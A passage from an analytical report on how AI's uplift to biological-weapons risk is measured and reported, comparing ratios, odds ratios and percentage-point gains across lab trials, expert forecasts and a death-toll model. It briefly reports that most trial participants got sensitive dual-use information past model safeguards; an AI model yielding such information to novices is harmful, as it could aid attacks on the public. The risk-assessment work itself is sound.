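Ratios and differences rank these tasks differently. RNA measurement has the largest ratio, but its gain of 3.8 points came from eight successes instead of five. Cell culture has by far the largest gain in points but a much smaller ratio.

Multiplying the success rates for the three tasks doesn't give the rate for completing all three, because the same able people tended to succeed at several tasks, and only those who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. Multiplying would give 1.2 percent for the internet group and 2.0 percent for the AI group. Both figures are far below the real rates, and they wrongly put the AI group ahead.

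Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate leads would be, because someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps, so an early lead tends to persist. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

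### The cell culture result in several forms

Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. Of the 77 people with AI, 53 succeeded (68.8 percent), compared with 42 of the 76 without it (55.3 percent).

| Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, relative | 68.8 ÷ 55.3 | 1.25, or 25% more successes |
| Successes, absolute | 68.8 − 55.3 | about 13.5 percentage points more |
| One extra success per N people | 1 ÷ 0.135 | seven or eight people |
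| Failures, relative | 31.2 ÷ 44.7 | 0.70, or 30% fewer failures |
| Odds ratio | (53 ÷ 24) ÷ (42 ÷ 34) | 1.79 |

The odds ratio makes the effect look largest, and a careless reader could take it to mean that AI made success 79 percent more likely, when the true figure is 25 percent. With a baseline success rate of 55.3 percent, the risk ratio would have been only 1.81 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded.

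The intervals include zero effect, so the benefit might be due to chance. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and makes significance easier to reach than the usual two-sided test, and the result still narrowly missed the 5 percent threshold (P = 0.059). "One extra success per N people" is a poor way to express this uncertainty. The interval of −1.8 to 28.1 points becomes anything from one extra success per four people to one fewer per 56, and N becomes infinite in between, at the point where AI makes no difference.

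Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and this difference did pass the threshold. But having AI may have influenced who kept coming, so random assignment no longer fully protects the comparison from bias.

Within the study's time limit, the AI group also had a shorter estimated average time to success, 33 days compared with 39 without AI. The difference of six days, or 15 percent, was statistically significant, and someone planning a laboratory course might care about it more than the final pass rate.

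### What the pooled estimate adds

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. For a "typical" task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 percent. (The upper limit happens to match the one for the main outcome, but that came from a different calculation.)

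Pooling uses the tasks that many people completed, so the estimate depends much less on nine successes. The pooled estimate is the best single summary of the trial if the model's assumptions are roughly right. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so a result on one task is evidence about the others. It also assumes that each person has a general skill level that carries over between tasks, and that a new task would resemble these five. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, but they picked among versions of the model by testing how well each predicted data not used to fit it.

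The ratio of 1.42 has no single baseline, so it can't be converted to one figure in percentage points. It would mean a gain of about 3 points if applied to the baseline for the core sequence and about 23 if applied to the baseline for cell culture. For pipetting, it would give an impossible success rate of 110 percent.

For the core sequence, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio is 0.79. The model in effect assumes that the AI group's shortfall was mostly due to chance, because that group did better on most of the other tasks. This is reasonable with so few successes, but readers also need the raw counts to see what happened.

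### Four times as accurate on written and coding tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices at computers instead of in a laboratory. ("Dual-use" knowledge has both peaceful and harmful uses.) Ten had backgrounds such as English, film and psychology. They answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and knew how to program, worked on coding and design problems, usually one each, either with AI or without it. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

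Participants with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The main finding is that these participants were "4.16× more accurate" than the controls, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues also report that, after statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

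These figures are not quite consistent. A rise from 5 to 17 percent is a ratio of 3.4, while 4.16 times 5 percent is nearly 21 percent. The paper labels the interval an odds-ratio interval, and an odds ratio of 4.16 from a baseline of 5 percent gives 18 percent, much closer to the reported 17 percent. The 4.16 figure is therefore almost certainly an odds ratio worded as a risk ratio. Accuracy rose to about three and a half times its baseline, a gain of 12 to 13 percentage points. With the baseline held at 5 percent, the interval corresponds to a gain of 7 to 22 points.

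Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of tasks. The table restates the results where their text gives scores for both groups. The coding task is one of three in its set.

| Task set | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 points |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 points |
| One coding task on DNA | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 points |
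| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

The paper's introduction calls the fourfold rise on human pathogens the "most extreme case", but virology troubleshooting and the coding task both have larger ratios, and the coding task also has twice the gain in points. On another coding task in the same set, both groups scored zero, so the difference is 0 points and the ratio is undefined.

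Zhang and colleagues show the control group's scores for the remaining four sets in a chart. The AI group averaged 25.3 percent on molecular biology, 42.2 percent on LAB-Bench (a test of practical research skills), and 27.8 percent on questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard general test). It beat the control group on every set except the long virology task.

The baseline in that exception was unusual because everyone received the key scientific paper in advance, so the internet group didn't have to find it. With a baseline of 58 percent, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.7. The researchers also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions, so this result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help with such work.

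Novices with AI scored 28 percent on virology troubleshooting, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on the same questions. Low scores are normal on this test because people had to select every correct statement from a list and no wrong ones. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90 minutes on sets like this one, so the comparison favours the novices.

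The study's main weakness is its small sample. Only ten people answered the written questions, usually two per question. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rotation, which balances out differences in ability among them but can't show how well they represent other novices.

### Why both results can be right

Both studies ran in 2025 with largely the same models, so differences in AI capability don't explain why one found a large effect and the other found almost none.

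People can use a model's help most easily on written questions, because they can submit its answer directly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 80 percent of the participants with AI asked a model directly for an answer. Even so, novices with AI scored 25 percent on molecular biology, well below the 49 percent that the best model scored alone. In a laboratory, people also have to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

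The internet groups also faced different obstacles. Someone with 90 minutes to answer a specialist question may never find the right paper. The laboratory participants had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and videos to copy, and more than half of those in the internet group learned to grow cells. AI could quadruple a success rate of 5 percent, but not one of 55 percent, because the rate can't exceed 100 percent.

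Novices with AI help can still lack knowledge as well as hands-on skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the Active Site trial. They looked at DNA assembly, which begins with choices that people can make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked.

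Twelve people in the AI group succeeded at this task, which is 16 percent of the whole group, 21 percent of the 56, or 41 percent of the 29. The last figure suggests that hands-on work was less of a barrier than it had seemed, although the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. As a rough upper guess, if all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at the 41 percent rate, about 32 percent of the AI group would have completed the task. That would be 14 points above the internet group's rate, or 1.75 times that rate.

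Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Newer models are also much stronger in general, so neither study gives a good estimate of what AI can do for novices at the end of 2026. This problem is hard to avoid. Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, notes in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR that four leading models came out while the trial was under way. He proposes running such trials about twice a year, and puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million.

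### Earlier and smaller trials

In 2024, RAND and OpenAI published trials in which people wrote plans or answered questions about biological attacks. Both reported results in points on a grading scale. RAND found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI. Plans scored slightly lower with one of the two models tested and slightly higher with the other.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 people who had doctorates in biology and 50 students. AI raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts' gain was about three and a half times the students' in relative terms, and 0.63 points larger in absolute terms. Points out of 10 are hard to connect to real risk.

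*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports an early test of AI's help with laboratory work rather than written tasks. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience spent about three days on a standard procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1, an older model than those in the two larger studies. One of the five people without AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with three of the five with it.

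This is a ratio of 3, or a gain of 40 percentage points. By Newcombe's method, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −16 to +73 points, so the trial could rule out very little. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which makes the comparison less clear.

The results after a second attempt are less clear. The paper gives the control group's total as three of five, but it describes only two successes, one at first and one later. Four of five succeeded with AI. With only five people in each group, one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, so the ratio is 1.3 or 2 and the gain is 20 or 40 points, depending on which control figure is right.

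### How summaries worded the results

Active Site's summary of its trial gives success rates of 5 percent with AI and 7 percent without, and shortly afterwards puts the uplift for an average novice between "0.69x and 2.4x". That range comes from the pooled model, which also uses data from the other tasks, but most readers would take it as the uncertainty around 5 and 7 percent. The interval for the raw counts starts at 0.24.

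The METR post fairly describes the trial as showing some signs of help at individual steps but no significant effect on the whole sequence. It also gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. That gain would bring the success rate to 3.3 times the baseline for the core sequence but only 1.3 times for cell culture, so the example should specify a task. The title of Rodriguez and colleagues' paper, which refers to why AI "didn't" uplift novices, goes further than the data, because the trial only failed to detect an effect on its main outcome and its interval still includes a doubling.

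The abstract of the Scale AI and SecureBio study leads with the multiple of 4.16 and leaves out the accuracies of 5 and 17 percent. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary, criticizes newsletter coverage for doing the same and argues that the figure is less impressive once readers see how low both accuracies are. Readers need both percentages, but calling them low is misleading without the experts' scores, because experts found some of these questions nearly as hard.

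The same abstract says that 89.6 percent of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. According to the body of the paper, these participants gave no indication of difficulty in their written comments, which is different from reporting that they had little.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) brings together results from two years of its own testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI models make non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write workable protocols for recreating a virus than the internet alone does. The headline refers to laboratory work, but this figure covers only written instructions. The article also reports AISI's finding that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which is closer to the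 headline but doesn't show how many would have succeeded without it.

The sentence that reports the multiple gives no success rate for either group. If "almost five times" is a risk ratio, the baseline can't have been much above 20 percent, but the rise could have been from 1 to 5 percent or from 15 to 75 percent. If it is an odds ratio, as in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the baseline has no such limit.

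## From task success to the probability of an attack

Suppose a trial finds that AI raises the share of novices who succeed at a laboratory task from 10 to 20 percent. Real attackers differ from the trial's volunteers, and their success rate without AI might be 1 percent or 50 percent. To estimate how much the same AI would help them, an analyst has to assume that some measure of its effect is the same in both groups. If AI doubles the success rate in both, attackers who start at 1 percent reach 2 percent, but if it adds 10 percentage points in both, they reach 11 percent.

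### Which figure carries over to another group

Doctors have the same problem when a trial's patients were sicker or healthier than their own. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* (Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, 2013) states that relative effects are, on average, more consistent than absolute ones. It advises reviewers to calculate a separate risk difference for each recognisable group of patients by applying the relative effect to that group's baseline risk.

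*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about drugs for high blood pressure and the risk of a stroke within five years.

| Patients | Strokes without the drug | Strokes with it | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild baseline risk | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.6 points |
| Moderate baseline risk | 20% | 12% | 0.6 | −8 points |

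The ratio from either group correctly predicts the result in the other, but the difference does not. For example, subtracting 8 percentage points from a 1.5 percent risk of stroke would give a negative risk.

Some statisticians think odds ratios carry over even better. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) considers two groups, each with and without treatment, and calculates how many combinations of the four probabilities would make each measure the same in both groups. The odds ratio has the most such combinations and the risk difference has the fewest, partly because a constant odds ratio never pushes a probability above 100 percent.

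*On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (Wang, 2022) objects that this count depends on the scale used for the probabilities and doesn't show which measure is more stable. That seems right, because a measure that could be constant in many imaginable cases may still vary in real ones. The evidence from real trials is also open to dispute, because statistical tests can be expected to reject a constant risk difference more often than a constant odds ratio, as *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) points out. In the stroke example, the odds ratio was slightly less stable than the risk ratio, at 0.60 in one group and 0.55 in the other. For rare outcomes, the choice between the two ratios makes little difference.

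Colnet and colleagues favour the risk difference for carrying results to a new population, provided the trial reports it separately for each relevant subgroup. An analyst can then average the differences, weighting each by the subgroup's share of the new population. If 90 percent of the new patients had a mild baseline risk and 10 percent a moderate one, the drug would lower their overall risk by 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 8, or about 1.3 percentage points. If an uplift trial reported gains separately for people with and without laboratory experience, an analyst could do the same calculation for any assumed mix of attackers.

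### Why novices may not fit the medical pattern

The stroke drug prevents events, whereas AI in an uplift trial adds successes that would not otherwise have happened. Colnet and colleagues show why this matters with a model based on Russian roulette. One round multiplies anyone's chance of surviving the year by five-sixths, but how much it multiplies their risk of dying depends on how high that risk already was. The risk rises about 168-fold for someone with a 0.1 percent chance of dying that year, but only 1.2-fold for someone with a 50 percent chance.

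AI might similarly turn a fixed share of failures into successes. In the invented trial, 90 of every 100 people fail without AI and 80 fail with it, so AI turns one-ninth of the failures into successes. The table applies this assumption and three others to groups with different baselines.

| What stays constant | Success with AI if the baseline is 0% | If it is 1% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
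| Risk ratio (2) | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Odds ratio (2.25) | 0% | 2.2% | 69% |
| Risk difference (10 points) | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| Share of failures rescued (one-ninth) | 11% | 12% | 56% |

At a baseline of 1 percent, the estimates differ sixfold. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) points out the problem in the 0 percent column, where assuming that either kind of ratio is constant implies that the exposure has no effect. This is a bad assumption for weapons, because the main fear is that AI will give people an ability they lack. The paper proposes using the share of people whose outcome the treatment changes. No trial can observe that share directly, since nobody can do the task for the first time both with and without AI.

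The right row depends on why people fail. If novices lack only knowledge that the model can supply, the last row is more plausible. If most of them lack the dexterity or patience for laboratory work, AI may help only the few who have it, and the ratio is the better guide. Another possibility is that AI does little for complete beginners or experts and most for people in between. *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* (Wang, Boissel and Nony, 2009) proposes a similar curve for medicine, on which patients at moderate risk gain most from a drug. Medicine reached its rule of thumb by comparing many trials. There are too few uplift trials to do the same, and they test different tasks.

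Attackers may also be more persistent than volunteers, who lose little by giving up. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overrate the importance of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to learn from instructions. They cite an extremist who succeeded at difficult chemistry and judge that three AI models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user through work on viruses. Case studies and conversations with models provide no success rate with or without AI, so they can't replace a trial, but they are a reason not to assume that attackers and volunteers have the same baseline success rate.

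### Carrying a result through a threat chain

Even an accurate success rate for attackers describes only one step. Take an invented threat chain of four steps, in which an attacker has a 10 percent chance of passing the first step, then 50, 20 and 50 percent chances of passing the others:

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

If AI doubles the chance at the first step, the whole chance doubles too:

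0.20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 percent

The ratio stays at 2 because the other three steps multiply both results by the same factor. The gain of 10 percentage points shrinks to half a point because only 5 percent (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) of the people who pass the first step get through the rest.

The same gain in points is worth more at a harder step.

| Where AI adds 10 points | Ratio at that step | Chance of completing the chain | Gain |
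|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 0.5% | 0 |
| First step (10% to 20%) | 2 | 1.0% | 0.5 points |
| Second step (50% to 60%) | 1.2 | 0.6% | 0.1 points |
| Third step (20% to 30%) | 1.5 | 0.75% | 0.25 points |
| Fourth step (50% to 60%) | 1.2 | 0.6% | 0.1 points |
| All four steps | | 2.16% | 1.66 points |

When AI helps at every step, the ratios multiply (2 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 4.32). The combined gain is 1.66 points, while the four separate gains add up to only 0.95 points. A developer who tests each step alone and finds modest effects could therefore underestimate the effect on the whole chain.

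*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argued in 2024 that better access to information might leave the likelihood of an attack low, because the later steps remain difficult. The invented chain supports this in absolute terms, since 1 percent is still low. But difficult later steps don't reduce the relative increase, so someone worried about a twofold increase at the first step should worry about a twofold increase overall.

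This arithmetic assumes that AI changes the odds of only the first step, and that people who reach a later step are equally likely to pass it whether or not they needed AI to get there. The second assumption is doubtful, since people who need AI to pass the first step may be worse at the rest. Of 1,000 attackers in the example, 100 pass the first step unaided and 5 complete the chain. AI helps another 100 past the first step. If 5 percent of them also finish, the total rises to 10, but if only 1 percent do, it rises to 6, and the ratio for the whole chain is 1.2 instead of 2. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the same able people tended to succeed at several tasks, which suggests that this concern is real.

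A step that nobody can pass cancels the gains from AI at every other step, but only while it blocks everyone. If the fourth step is impassable now and later becomes passable half the time, attackers with AI will succeed 1 percent of the time and attackers without it 0.5 percent. If AI makes the step passable only for attackers who use it, the ratio is infinite because the success rate without AI is zero, and only the absolute figure indicates the size of the risk.

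### Repeated attempts

Attackers who fail may try again. The formula for at least one event in n years, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies to n independent tries that each succeed with probability p. For ten tries at the first step of the chain, this gives:

Without AI: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

With AI: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

| Tries | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 10 points |
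| 5 | 41% | 67% | 1.6 | 26 points |
| 10 | 65% | 89% | 1.4 | 24 points |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 1.1 | 11 points |

The ratio falls with every extra try, because attackers increasingly succeed without AI. The difference first grows and then shrinks. With ten tries at the first step and one at each of the others, the chance of completing the whole chain is about 3.3 percent without AI and 4.5 percent with it. That is a gain of 1.2 points, compared with half a point when attackers get a single try. The lower ratio is therefore not reassuring, because an attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed and gains more from AI in absolute terms.

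Retries change the ratio much less when each try is unlikely to succeed. With ten attempts at the entire chain, the chance of at least one success would be 4.9 percent without AI and 9.6 percent with it, a ratio of almost 2.

This calculation again assumes that tries are independent, which may not be true. The 10 percent might mean that one person in ten can do the task every time and the other nine never can. Ten tries would then give the same success rate as one, and the ratio would stay at 2. Real people probably fall between the two cases, since some learn from failure and others repeat the same mistake. An analyst should also check whether a trial's success rate already includes retries. Active Site's participants could try as often as they liked for eight weeks, so putting their success rates through the formula would count those retries twice.

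### More people choosing to try

The yearly chance of a successful attack also depends on how many people attempt one. When successful attacks are rare, this chance is roughly the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. One attempt every two years with a 0.5 percent chance of success gives a yearly chance of 0.25 percent. If AI doubles the chance of success and also makes attempts 50 percent more frequent, the yearly chance rises to 0.75 percent. That is three times the baseline, but even a perfect trial of the attackers' skill would have shown only a doubling.

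If AI draws in less skilled attackers, it could even look harmless when measured by success per attempt. Suppose ten skilled attackers each have a 1 percent chance of success, and AI leads 30 beginners, each with a 0.1 percent chance, to try as well. Expected successes rise 30 percent, from 0.10 to 0.13, while the average chance per attempt falls from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent.

Trials can't measure this effect, because the researchers decide who attempts the task. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cites estimates that only 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Even if AI brought another 30,000 people to that level, the risk would double only if they were as likely as the original 30,000 to attempt an attack and to succeed. Righetti's model estimates such quantities separately. Another approach is to ask experts to estimate the probability of an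 attack directly.

### The 2025 expert survey

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* was the largest survey of this kind when it came out. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Most experts had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

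Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 percent a year. In the scenario where AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of how to troubleshoot experiments, the median rose to 1.5 percent. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

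The median estimate rises fivefold, or by 1.2 percentage points. Neither figure is a measured effect of AI. Part of the increase may come from experts expecting that if AI passes the test early, AI will also be more capable in other respects. The two estimates are also group medians, so their ratio doesn't show by what factor a typical expert raised their own estimate.

A human-caused epidemic isn't necessarily an attack, either. In a later survey, the institute counted laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. If the 2025 respondents did the same, the ratio for attacks alone could be much higher than five. For example, if attacks account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3 percent baseline and AI doesn't affect accidents, the probability of an attack would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 percent, a factor of 13. The absolute increase would still be 1.2 points, so it is the safer figure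 to quote when the baseline mixes several causes.

Experts were optimistic about safeguards. In a different scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies took measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The lower forecast also assumed that the most advanced models stayed proprietary, so nobody could download them.

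| Way of stating the effect of the safeguards | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in yearly risk, absolute | 0.85 percentage points |
| Fall in yearly risk, relative | 68% |
| Share of the AI-related increase removed | 89% |
| Remaining increase over the baseline | 0.1 points, or one-third |

The last two rows compare the forecast with a baseline that doesn't assume mandatory screening. Screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, so the baseline with screening would probably be below 0.3 percent. The safeguards may therefore remove less than 89 percent of AI's own contribution, though they would still reduce the total risk by the full 0.85 percentage points.

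### How the press worded it

The institute's summary gave the two percentages. TIME, which reported the story first, ran the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". Its article gives both percentages, so readers could work out the absolute increase, and warns that forecasts of rare events are unreliable. Neither TIME nor Inside Telecom's *AI Could Be Behind the Next Deadly Pandemic* stated the increase as 1.2 percentage points. Inside Telecom wrote of estimates "surging fivefold to 1.5%", which leaves readers to calculate the baseline.

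TIME's opening also changed the baseline. It says that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier, but the survey compared two scenarios for 2028. TIME based the link to the present on a finding by SecureBio, which helped with the study, that OpenAI's o3 model already matched top virologists on the test in April 2025. Most participants had expected this only after 2030. Inside Telecom went further and reported that AI tools "now allow non-experts to engineer deadly pandemics", which the survey had not asked the experts to establish.

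TIME also reported that safeguards could bring the risk "back down to 0.4%", after mentioning only the rise to 1.5 percent. A reader would conclude that safeguards remove 1.1 percentage points, but the 0.4 percent figure should be compared with the 1.25 percent scenario. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, could easily lead readers to the same mistake, because it gives the 0.3, 1.5 and 0.4 percent figures but omits the 1.25 percent figure.

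### What later forecasts added

Later forecasts were much lower than the roughly 1.5 percent one might expect if o3 had met the survey's condition by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the institute's survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results of Active Site's trial were known. Their median forecast for 2028 was 0.3 percent, even though Active Site had first approached the institute in August 2025, months after the o3 result. This was a different panel, and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the estimate. The lower forecast suggests that passing the test worried forecasters less than the 2025 survey implied.

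The forecasts behind the median also varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more, a 200-fold gap. After learning that AI had not significantly helped the novices, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, a relative drop of a third and an absolute drop of 0.1 percentage points.

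The forecasters also said what they would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models found larger effects. Their answers are close to a direct estimate of how task success translates into yearly risk.

| Imagined success rate with AI | Relative to 5% | Median outbreak risk | Relative to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.3% | 4.3 |

Unlike in the invented chain, the risk here grows by a smaller factor than the success rate, probably because accidents and skilled attackers contribute to the total whether or not novices improve. If novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3 percent risk, and their contribution grows in proportion to their success rate, the total would be 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7 percent in the second row and 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2 percent in the third. These totals are very close to the forecasts, although the forecasters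 may not have reasoned this way. In absolute terms, each additional percentage point of success in the trial adds about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk.

After seeing the results, the panel expected a success rate with AI of 7 percent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the virology test, so these figures may also be too low.

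The Forecasting Research Institute has since published broader forecasts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, involving weapons or not, that kills more than 10 percent of humanity. This time the institute itself led with a multiple, "roughly 5x", for rapid compared with slow AI progress. That multiple compares the risk by 2050, which is 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. By 2030, the risk is 0.08 percent with slow progress and 1 percent with rapid progress, which is 12.5 times as high but a difference of less than 1 percentage point.

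## From attack probability to expected deaths

A 1 percent yearly chance of an attack is far more serious if the attack would kill millions than if it would kill 50. Righetti's model, published by the nonprofit GovAI, therefore estimates the number of deaths as well as the probability of an attack. It covers one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people releases an engineered virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, so its totals probably understate overall biological risk.

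Righetti defines the hypothetical AI system, which has no added safeguards, by two test results. In a randomised trial, 11 percent of science graduates using the system would be able to make a virus as complex as influenza, compared with 1 percent of a control group with the internet and AI from 2023. The system would also help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier RAND study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

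### The six parameters

The model estimates expected deaths per year by multiplying six numbers:

people × laboratory success × practical success × willingness × escalation × deaths per epidemic

It does this for three groups of potential attackers. In the table, an arrow marks a value that the AI would change.

| Parameter | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
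|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Able to overcome obstacles outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million of those able | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

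The number of people is one of the firmer estimates because it starts from US degree records. Righetti scales these up to the world and excludes people who could not pay for equipment.

An uplift trial measures laboratory success. The AI multiplies the graduates' success rate by 11 and the biologists' by only 2, but the biologists gain 20 percentage points and the graduates gain 10. Only the graduates' figure comes from the imagined trial. Righetti assumes that an AI this helpful would help the other groups too.

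Putting the trial result straight into the model may overstate the gain. The trial would reward people for succeeding within three months, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month of effort would last three. If only that third gained 10 points, the average gain would be about 3 points. But attackers who kept going longer than the trial might gain more.

Practical success means getting past obstacles such as suppliers' checks and the police. Righetti estimated the rate of success partly from past attempts, including 48 recorded cases in which individuals sought biological agents, 10 of them successfully. AI's help with planning should raise this rate. But the graduates who need AI for the laboratory work would probably be less capable than those who could already do it, which should lower the rate. Righetti assumes that the two effects cancel out, leaving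 the rate unchanged.

Willingness is the chance that a capable person attempts an attack in a given year. Righetti bases it on a few comparable plots and other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, and gives less weight to a survey. Righetti assumes the AI doubles willingness among both graduates and everyone else, because people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. For graduates, the increase is 3 in 100 million.

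The last two parameters have the same values with and without the AI. Righetti gets the 20 percent chance of escalation by multiplying judgements of 40, 50 and 80 percent. The exact product is 16 percent, so rounding it to 20 percent raises the expected deaths by a quarter. The average of 2.5 million deaths draws on the record of natural epidemics.

| Step | Without the AI | With the AI | Ratio | Difference |
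|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science graduates able to make the virus | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 points |
| People able to overcome both kinds of obstacle | 89,000 | 981,000 | 11 | 892,000 |
| Releases per year | 0.008 | 0.057 | 7 | 0.049 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 | 0.9 points |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 7 | 12,000 |

The releases per year come from multiplying the values in the first table, and the other rows are Righetti's results. The ratio falls from 11 to 7 because, without the AI, biologists account for about three-quarters of the releases, and their contribution only doubles with it.

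### How much of the increase comes from the trial result

The yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, but Righetti changes several parameters at once. Changing them one after another shows how much each contributes. The figures below come from multiplying central values, so they differ slightly from the simulated results of 0.15 and 1.05 percent.

| Changes so far | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Ratio to baseline | Gain over baseline |
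|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 | 0 |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% | 2.9 | 0.31 points |
| Biologists' success doubles | 0.59% | 3.7 | 0.43 points |
| Everyone else's success rises tenfold | 0.69% | 4.2 | 0.53 points |
| Willingness doubles outside the biologists | 1.14% | 7.0 | 0.97 points |

The effect a trial would measure roughly triples the risk and accounts for about a third of the gain in percentage points. The rest of the gain depends on assumptions about people outside the trial and about motives. Of these assumptions, the doubling of willingness matters most, because it applies to a pool of capable people that the AI has already enlarged. Righetti finds the same interaction in a more extreme case. Raising graduates' laboratory success to 10 percent alone leaves the total below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their willingness to 1 per million alone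 leaves it below 33,000. Doing both brings it above 100,000.

### Means and medians

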